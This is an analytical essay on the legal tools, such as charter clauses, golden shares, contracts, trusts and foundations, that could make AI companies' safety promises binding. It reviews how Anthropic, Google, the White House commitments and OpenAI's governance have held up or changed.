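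Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must first adopt a resolution recommending a charter amendment. Holders of a majority of all the voting stock must then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of only 70 per cent of the stock take part, the amendment needs about 71 per cent of the votes they cast. Shareholders can't start the process, but they can elect directors who will.

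Delaware has no equivalent of an eternity clause, since a company may amend its charter "in any and as many respects as may be desired". But the charter can make a clause harder to change by requiring a larger vote. If changing a safety clause takes two-thirds of the stock, then by default changing that requirement also takes two-thirds, so a smaller majority can't lower the threshold first and then amend the clause.

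The holders of a class of shares also get a separate vote on any amendment that would harm the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights". The Delaware Supreme Court interpreted this phrase narrowly in a 2024 case about Fox and Snap. Both companies had amended their charters to protect officers from some claims for damages, and the court held that the ability to bring such claims was not a special right of a class. Founders who want the holders of a class to be able to protect a safety rule should therefore write that power into the charter.

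The class can consist of a single share, often called a golden share. The United States government has held one in U.S. Steel since 2025, which lets it block decisions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh. An AI firm could give a safety charity a golden share with a veto over changes to the safety clause. Anthropic has used a special class of shares for a different purpose, to let trustees elect directors. The holder of a golden share can always consent to a change, so the firm will try to persuade it, and the restraint works only while the holder refuses.

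### Public benefit corporations

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* rules give directors wide discretion in balancing profit against the company's other aims. A director meets her duty to balance them if she is informed and has no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have made the same decision. Owning shares in the company is not in itself a conflict.

Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so a member of the public who fears a dangerous model can't sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can. In a private company, they must together own at least 2 per cent of the stock, which is $10 billion of shares if the company is worth $500 billion. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million of them is enough. Going public therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to sue a large PBC, although the new shareholders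 may care more about profit than the old ones did.

Delaware law once made PBC status harder to change. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the approval of two-thirds of the stock for an ordinary company to become a PBC or for a PBC to return to ordinary status. Delaware dropped both rules in 2020. A PBC can now give up its status by an ordinary charter amendment, unless its charter requires a larger vote.

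PBC status alone is thus a weak restraint, because it protects directors who want to give up profit for safety but does little to compel other directors to do so.

### Ways around a charter clause

Managers who can't amend a clause may be able to replace the charter that contains it. *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (Fioravanti, 2024), a Court of Chancery judgment, shows how. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required two-thirds of the voting power to amend or repeal certain articles. Its chief executive, Jeff Green, controlled about 49 per cent of the votes. In 2024 the board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation with a new charter that would be inconsistent with some of those articles. Conversion needed only a majority, so Green was about one percentage point short of the required vote instead of nearly eighteen.

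The judge rejected a shareholder's argument that replacing the whole charter amounted to repealing the protected articles. Delaware courts treat each procedure in the company statute as independent, so a company may use one procedure to reach a result that it couldn't reach by another. The drafters had applied the two-thirds rule to charter amendments but not to conversions.

The same reasoning applies to mergers. In *Warner* (1989), the charter gave some shareholders a vote on changes that would harm their rights, but the court held that they had no vote on a merger with the same effect. In *Avatex* (1998), the charter covered changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and those words gave the shareholders a vote. In a case decided between the two, a charter that covered changes "by amendment" or "otherwise" was not enough, because it didn't mention mergers. An AI firm's founders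 should therefore name mergers, consolidations and conversions in the clause that grants the vote.

Managers can also avoid a charter clause without amending it, by moving the business. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* rules require a majority of the stock to approve a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, but shareholders get no vote on a transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary unless the charter gives them one. If a safety clause binds only the parent, a subsidiary might release a model that the clause would have blocked. Shareholders also don't normally vote when the company pledges its assets to a lender, who can take them if the company doesn't repay. A good clause would require the parent to hold its subsidiaries to the same rule, and forbid it to sell, license or pledge a model unless the other party accepts the rule too.

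Issuing new shares can also defeat a supermajority rule. Founders with 35 per cent of the votes can block any change that needs a two-thirds majority. If the firm issues new voting shares equal to a quarter of the existing ones and the founders buy none, their stake falls to 28 per cent and they lose the veto. The board can usually issue shares without asking shareholders if the charter has already authorized them. A golden share avoids this problem because its veto doesn't shrink as the firm raises money.

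### Promises that bind future boards

Directors owe the company fiduciary duties, which require them to act with care and in its interests. Delaware courts have long objected when a board tries to stop its successors from using their own judgment. In *Quickturn* (1998), an electronics company resisting a hostile takeover had a "poison pill", which makes a takeover prohibitively expensive unless the board cancels it. The bidder was trying to replace the directors, so the board added a rule that a newly elected board could not cancel the pill for six months if doing so would help the bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the rule because it would have prevented the new directors from fully exercising their powers in that time.

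In *Omnicare* (2003), the board of NCS Healthcare, a struggling company, agreed to put a merger to a shareholder vote whatever happened, and two shareholders with a majority of the votes promised to vote for it. Omnicare then made a much better offer, which NCS could no longer accept. By three votes to two, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the board should have kept a "fiduciary out", a term that lets directors withdraw from a deal if their duties require it. Many lawyers have criticised the decision because the directors had reason to fear losing the only firm offer they had.

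Under these cases, a board can still make long contracts. If it signs a ten-year lease, its successors must pay the rent. But Delaware law is suspicious of contracts that restrict how future directors govern the company. A safety promise may well do that, because it limits what a future board can decide.

When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public, it agreed not to take a long list of actions without the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis. In *Moelis* (2024), the Court of Chancery found that these approval rights together left the board with too little authority, and that the company should have put them in its charter.

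The decision worried lawyers because many companies had signed similar agreements. Delaware's General Assembly responded within months by passing *Senate Bill 313* (2024). Since 1 August 2024, a company has been able to promise current or prospective shareholders by contract that it won't do something, or won't do it without the consent of a named person or body, even if its charter doesn't mention the arrangement. The company must get something in return, and its board sets the minimum.

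An AI firm could use this to make a binding promise to a safety charity. The charity might buy a few shares, pay an agreed sum and receive a promise that the firm won't release certain models without its approval. But the promise would still have several weaknesses:

- The charity can sue the company but not its directors, because the statute doesn't authorize penalties against them.
- Directors still owe their fiduciary duties when they decide whether to keep the contract, and a court can set a contract aside if making or performing it breaches those duties.
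- A contract term that conflicts with the charter is unenforceable, so the firm might try to escape by amending its charter.

According to the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a charter clause can also give a shareholder the power to carry out a corporate act directly, whereas a contract gives her only a remedy if the company breaks it. If the remedy is money, a company with a profitable model may decide to break the contract and pay. Founders who can get enough votes should therefore put the promise in the charter as well as in a contract.

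The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* decision in January 2026 because the shareholder had sued too late, nine years after the agreement (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court reasoned that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so the agreement was "voidable", meaning that a court could cancel it if someone objected in time, and not "void", meaning invalid from the start. The court didn't decide whether the approval rights would have been valid if he had sued promptly.

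In May 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the same rule in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* to a shareholder who had waited more than three years to sue. She argued that she could still challenge how the company had used the agreement, but she had not alleged that anyone had exercised the approval rights it granted. If a charity used such rights to veto a profitable release, a shareholder might therefore be able to challenge the veto itself, however old the contract was.

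The 2024 statute leaves *Quickturn* and *CA v. AFSCME* in place, because in both cases the company received nothing in return for the restriction. A board still can't bind its successors to a safety policy just by passing a resolution. The bar on binding future boards therefore mostly limits which instrument a company can use, and the charter remains the safest.

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argues that a contract could ban particular transactions, such as selling assets to profit-making firms, but could not specify which chief executive to hire or how to weigh safety against business in every case. He adds that a firm with too many fixed constraints could not compete at the frontier. These limits are a good reason to reserve contracts and charter clauses for a few acts that outsiders can observe, and to rely on carefully chosen directors for everything else.

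### Irrevocable licences

A licence gives someone permission to use property such as a patent or software. An owner that makes a licence irrevocable cannot withdraw it, and neither can its successors. American bankruptcy law also generally lets a licensee keep its rights to patents and software if the owner goes bankrupt and abandons the contract, so a licence is one of the few promises that can outlast the firm that made it.

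In 2012 Twitter announced that it wouldn't use its engineers' patents in offensive lawsuits without the inventors' consent, and that the promise would carry over to anyone who bought the patents. An AI firm could similarly give everyone an irrevocable licence to use its safety tools, so that later managers couldn't withhold them from rivals.

Licences give permission, so they suit promises to share better than promises to withhold. A firm could still use one to back a safety promise by licensing valuable patents to a competitor, effective the day it breaks the promise. The patents should not cover anything dangerous, and licensing the model itself would only spread the risk.

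### Trusts and foundations

Someone who creates an irrevocable trust hands property to trustees and gives up the power to take it back. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue if the trustees misuse the property. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and courts traditionally refused to enforce one unless its purpose was charitable. Delaware now allows noncharitable purpose trusts and lets their terms name someone to enforce them.

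The choice of enforcer matters a great deal, because a court can't protect a purpose if the only people who can sue want it ignored. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a trust that they helped to design and that the company and some of its long-standing shareholders can enforce.

The best-known company to adopt a purpose trust is the outdoor clothing maker Patagonia. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares, 2 per cent of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the other 98 per cent, which are non-voting, to a nonprofit that spends the profits on protecting nature. The trust approves the choice of directors and any change to the company's charter.

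Four years is too short to tell whether Patagonia's arrangement will last, and the family still helps guide the trust. The company also had no outside shareholders to satisfy. An AI firm that needs billions of dollars from investors would have to persuade them to accept shares with little or no control.

Denmark has used a similar arrangement for much longer. Its industrial foundations are nonprofit bodies with no owners that control businesses, usually because the founder gave them the voting shares. Well-known examples control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. Founders can't take the shares back, a public authority supervises the foundations, and a foundation's board needs official consent to change its charter.

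The economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues have found that Danish companies owned by foundations tend to survive longer than others, borrow less and change their managers less often. Their average profits also compare well with those of ordinary companies, which surprised economists because a foundation has no owner who gets richer when the business does well. Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann studied 113 such companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that they performed better when the foundation's leadership kept more distance from the company's management, perhaps because it could judge results more objectively.

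These findings show that a company can succeed without outside investors, but they don't show that foundation ownership makes companies last longer. Founders mostly give foundations companies that are already doing well, so firms that fail early rarely become foundation-owned. Breweries and drug companies can also fund much of their growth from profits, while AI developers have depended on very large amounts of new capital.

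Foundation control also protects the foundation's power more than it protects any particular promise. In October 2025 the chair of Novo Nordisk and six other directors announced that they would leave after a dispute with the foundation, which wanted faster and deeper changes to the board as the company lost ground to competitors. The foundation used its power to press for better commercial results. An AI firm's foundation could do the same unless its charter put safety first.

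US tax law is another obstacle, because it generally bars a private foundation from holding more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock, counting shares held by the foundation's insiders. Congress made an exception in 2018 for companies that a foundation owns outright and that give all their profits to charity, but a company with ordinary investors wouldn't qualify. The limit doesn't apply to public charities, which raise money more widely.

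### What a court can change

Even an irrevocable trust can be changed. Delaware law lets the person who created it, the trustees and the beneficiaries rewrite its terms if they all agree, and sometimes lets trustees move the property into a new trust with different terms. Courts can also change how trustees run a trust when circumstances arise that its creator didn't foresee. For charitable gifts, a doctrine called *cy pres* ("as near as possible") lets a court choose a similar purpose when the original one becomes impossible, impractical or illegal.

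A court can properly test a change only if someone opposes it. For charities, that is usually the state's attorney general, but Tallarita considers attorneys general too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits.

The Barnes Foundation shows how financial pressure can undo a restraint. Albert Barnes, an American art collector, directed that after his death his paintings stay exactly where they hung in his gallery outside Philadelphia. By the early 2000s the foundation was short of money, and three charities offered to help it raise $150 million if it moved the collection into the city. A judge allowed the move in 2004, with the support of Pennsylvania's attorney general, after concluding that the foundation could not otherwise survive.

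A Californian court was stricter in 1986. Beryl Buck had left oil shares to help the needy in Marin County, and their value had risen enormously. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, wanted to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. The court refused to allow this because the foundation could still spend the money in Marin, even if it might do more good elsewhere.

The Barnes Foundation lost its restraint because it could no longer afford to comply with it. Founders who put a safety rule in a trust can reduce this risk by giving the trust enough money of its own that it never depends on the firm or its investors. They can also specify which parts of the rule the trustees may adapt and what should happen if the purpose becomes impossible, so a later judge has less to guess.

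## What has become of AI firms' promises that had no restraint behind them?

AI firms have mostly put their safety promises in policies and public statements, such as the principles OpenAI published in 2018, rather than in charter clauses, contracts or trusts. How well firms have kept these promises is the baseline for judging promises backed by a restraint, because a restraint is worth its drawbacks only if the firm would otherwise have broken its word.

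### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse.

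Anthropic (2023) promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements of the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not rate its own models as safer on the grounds that rivals' models were just as dangerous. It foresaw one exception, an emergency in which a "clearly bad actor" such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and said it would consult governments before making that exception.

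Anthropic described its commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy, and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. It did so in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement that welcomed the British government's support for such policies.

But Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors. The trustees could object but could not veto a change. The only notice Anthropic had to give the public was to publish the new text before it took effect.

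### Three revisions before the pledge went

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the pledge but loosened the tests behind it. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because it found that the best ones changed too often. It promised instead to argue that each model was far enough from the danger threshold. It also extended the time between rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of revisions, in which it admits that it finished its latest round three days late but says it considered the added risk minimal.

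In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) before it built models of the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat steps. Under the old rule it would have needed ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model, and it applied ASL-3 protections for the first time that May. That month it also exempted itself from having to stop thefts by staff with access to the systems that process a model's weights, saying that too few people had such access to affect the risk much.

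The most important change was in a footnote. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk, and said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. This was close to the excuse it had rejected in 2023. The change log's summaries of versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 don't mention this change, so someone who read only the log would have thought the pledge was intact.

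### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day the company announced it. Anthropic used to promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, and only for "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

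| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every rival | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival is close behind and careless | No promise to delay |
| It can't tell which situation it is in | To use its best judgment |

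The promise to delay therefore lapses when a careless rival is close, which is when managers will most want to go ahead. Anthropic itself decides whether there is strong enough evidence that it has a lead or that its rivals are safe. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would not trigger a delay unless it could also speed up AI research enough to meet the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic says it will keep protections against such weapons at least as strong as ASL-3.

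Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests were too weak to show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results arrived. Second, governments had not acted as it had hoped. Third, no single company could meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

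These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. If five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. If one developer stops, this falls to 7.8 per cent. But if its absence makes the other four less careful, so that each has a 2.5 per cent chance, the total is back at 9.6 per cent.

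The argument depends on how much a careful firm restrains its rivals by continuing to compete, and Anthropic offered no estimate of that. A pause could also reduce the danger by persuading rivals or governments to take it seriously. All five developers can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

Critics also replied that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on its rivals, it could have said so in 2023. Some of its reasons for the reversal rest on new information, such as the ambiguous tests and governments' slow response. But it had foreseen the pressure from rivals and promised to resist it. By Strotz's definition, that part of the reversal looks like time inconsistency.

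Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still preferred that Anthropic break its commitments openly rather than silently or just before a release. Anthropic did act early by this standard, since it said the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, call this the most significant update to the policy so far. The update also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other firms are already imposing, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. That gives the trustees a veto in roughly the situation where the promise to delay lapses. But the board can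 remove the veto by amending the policy, and it only has to consult the trustees to do so.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. The company may now publish a new version on the day it takes effect, without advance notice.

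Anthropic paid no fine and lost no deposit when it dropped the pledge, because it had never put any money at risk. It did lose some goodwill. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, whom the company once counted among its closest allies. Investors seem to have minded less, since they valued Anthropic at $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026.

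### Google's list of things it would not build

Google made a simpler promise and dropped it more abruptly. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

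Google's list of principles had some effect. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive.

In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, said that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google kept a general promise to respect international law and human rights. Its management could make the change alone and without warning. But the old list was so specific that anyone could see it had gone, while few people would have noticed Anthropic's footnote.

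### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including to test models for dangers, protect them from theft and label AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Any of them could stop keeping a commitment without a vote, an announcement or a penalty, and nobody had the job of checking. Nobody had the job of checking OpenAI's promise in the summer of 2023 to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research, either.

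*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the original wording of the eight commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company gets a yes only if its own documents show that it did what it promised.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60 per cent, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments.

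The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17 per cent, or about eight yeses out of a possible 48. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some hardly developed models, so they had few weights to protect, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. A high score doesn't prove that the commitments worked either, because a company may have reported things it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, suit each company's business and come with a public progress report, for example after six months.

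### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force.

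The auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody had to check anything, as long as the public learns what the auditor finds. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Because the accord is legally unenforceable, Clayton can't use it to compel a company to do anything. OpenAI has since signed up outside evaluators, but the accord deserves little credit because Altman had promised them access before it existed.

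Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the EU's AI Act, and rated the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design. The ratings are one analyst's judgment. Rost included the commitments despite their weakness because they govern the most capable systems in practice.

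### Promises kept at a price

AI firms have sometimes kept promises that nothing forced them to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic could not be sure whether its new model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. Its policy required it to act as if the model had, unless it could rule this out, so it added filters that blocked dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic kept this promise in a case where it later judged the cost to the company reasonable.

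Anthropic has also met a goal that it explicitly called nonbinding. In February 2026 it set out to build a system that would find as many ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders it paid for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it succeeded in October, nearly three months ahead of its target date. But Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal never required it to give up a sale.

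Anthropic made the clearest sacrifice in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models. It also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, giving it six more weeks to improve its security and move technical staff to safety work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Dario Amodei acknowledged "costly delays" but said no particular danger had prompted the extra six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones.

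Anthropic's shares rose on the news, Nolan reports, so investors may expect such restraint to be profitable. One day's trading is weak evidence for that, and investors might react differently to a longer pause. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

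Anthropic had not promised in advance to make this pause, so the pause is better evidence of what its present managers are willing to do than of whether a promise would hold them, or their successors, once they no longer wanted to keep it. The managers can also end the pause whenever they like. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and he is now asking for laws requiring testing by governments or other outsiders.

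## How did OpenAI's founding restraints change?

OpenAI backed its early promises with stronger restraints than Google or Anthropic applied to the pledges they dropped. A nonprofit controlled the company, investors could earn only a limited return, and a board whose independent members held no shares could dismiss the chief executive. The company also promised to stop competing with a safer rival, but nothing enforced that promise. Since then, OpenAI has removed the profit cap, and the board has dismissed the chief executive once, but he was reinstated. The nonprofit still has control, but only as long as its own directors want to keep it.

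### Control by a nonprofit

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. They declared that it was not for "the private gain of any person" and agreed that the foundation would own the technology, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's ruling in Musk's later lawsuit over how OpenAI had changed (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

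By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that donations could pay for the research. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit, and then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the subsidiary.

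The nonprofit's directors kept the legal power to run the subsidiary, but the nonprofit now had little else. In a dispute between the two, the subsidiary would have the staff and the models. The founders could have forbidden the transfer of these assets, but only the attorneys general, or perhaps a donor, could then have enforced the rule against the board.

In 2024 the nonprofit also cut the mission statement in its yearly tax filings from several sentences to one, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). AGI is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The new sentence doesn't mention safety. A tax filing can't change the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the edit is mainly evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted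 to emphasise.

### The promise to help a safer rival

In 2018 the company published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, not a corporate charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

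This was a remarkable promise for a company, but it fails most of Schelling's tests. OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI, and it left the details to future "case-by-case agreements". No outsider had an obvious right to sue. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

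In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omitted the 2018 promise, according to Euronews (2026). That month Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wrote that the remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. Wide sharing addresses the danger of one company having too much power, but it does nothing about the danger of several companies hurrying, which the 2018 promise addressed.

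### The cap on profit

OpenAI's 2019 subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it capped profits because an uncapped company might release something catastrophically dangerous while trying to "capture value without bound".

The caps were very high. An OpenAI witness testified that investors and staff would receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received any of the remaining profit. Microsoft's returns were capped at $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on the $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion on the $10 billion in 2023. The 2023 cap would grow by 20 per cent a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded, it would reach roughly $370 billion by 2034.

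The cap on investors' returns had little effect on ordinary commercial pressure. It was designed to matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, but OpenAI's owners could remove it before that happened. Investors would always agree to lift a limit on their own returns, and the nonprofit, the only party with a reason to refuse, needed their money. SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year.

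The cap on investors' returns ended with the restructuring of October 2025, which gave everyone ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors the rest. Altman had said that a cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

Whether the nonprofit lost money by this depends on how much the company eventually pays out. If the old cap was $250 billion and the company pays out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the cap and gets $78 billion with its 26 per cent of the shares. At a payout of $1 trillion, it would have received $750 billion and now gets $260 billion. The nonprofit gets the same amount under both arrangements at a payout of about $338 billion (250 divided by 0.74). This estimate leaves out the growth in Microsoft's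 limit and the nonprofit's right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold. Under the old terms, investors gained nothing from risks taken in pursuit of profits beyond the cap, whereas they now get 74 cents of every extra dollar.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned. Nobody seriously disputed their right to do this. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did.

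The following Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. The company offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back.

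| Who | What they held | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Legal control of the company | Dismiss the chief executive |
| Staff | The skills to build the models, and shares they were about to sell at a valuation of $86 billion | Leave together |
| Microsoft | The data centres OpenAI ran on, and a licence to its technology | Hire the staff and continue the work |
| Other investors | The money for the staff's share sale | Call off the sale |

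If the directors had stood firm, they would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while Altman carried on the same work at Microsoft with no nonprofit above him and no profit cap. Even a director who cared only about safety might have preferred to give way and leave the nonprofit in charge of a working laboratory. When an executive warned that the board's decision would destroy the company, Toner reportedly replied that this could be consistent with its mission. She had a point, since the directors owed their duty to humanity and not to shareholders. But destroying the company would have served the mission only if the research had stopped, and Microsoft's offer meant it would continue.

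Over the weekend the board also approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, Reuters reported at the time. He declined. A merger would have come close to what the 2018 charter described, but by then the directors could not have persuaded the staff to go along with it.

Judging by the table, I think better preparation could have changed the outcome but not the balance of power. The directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave the staff no detailed reasons, and had not prepared Microsoft or secured a lasting replacement for Altman. A board with a clear account of what he had done might have kept more of the staff. But the staff stood to lose a great deal of money if the share sale collapsed, and many were loyal to Altman. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

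The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board and reported its findings in March 2024. It concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, that they had dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust rather than concern about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his dismissal. The episode is therefore good evidence about a board's power to dismiss a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence about whether staff would revolt against a board that blocked one dangerous model. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board that March.

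### The 2025 restructuring

As early as February 2022, Altman had shared with Microsoft plans to end the nonprofit's formal control. OpenAI proposed this publicly in 2024, when it announced plans to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. But a nonprofit's assets must be used for its charitable purpose, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could go to court to stop the plan.

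Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025, after pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Jennings and Bonta changed the outcome, though attorneys general may usually be too busy to police nonprofits, as Tallarita argues. The two had unusual leverage because OpenAI's investors wanted the deal closed by a deadline.

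The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, although neither attorney general described that power as exclusive. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for decisions that include changing its mission, selling material assets and creating most new kinds of shares that could vote on directors. The Foundation must also approve changes that would single out the Class N shares for harm, "including by way of merger or otherwise". This wording covers changes made through a merger, closing the gap that defeated the shareholders in *Warner*.

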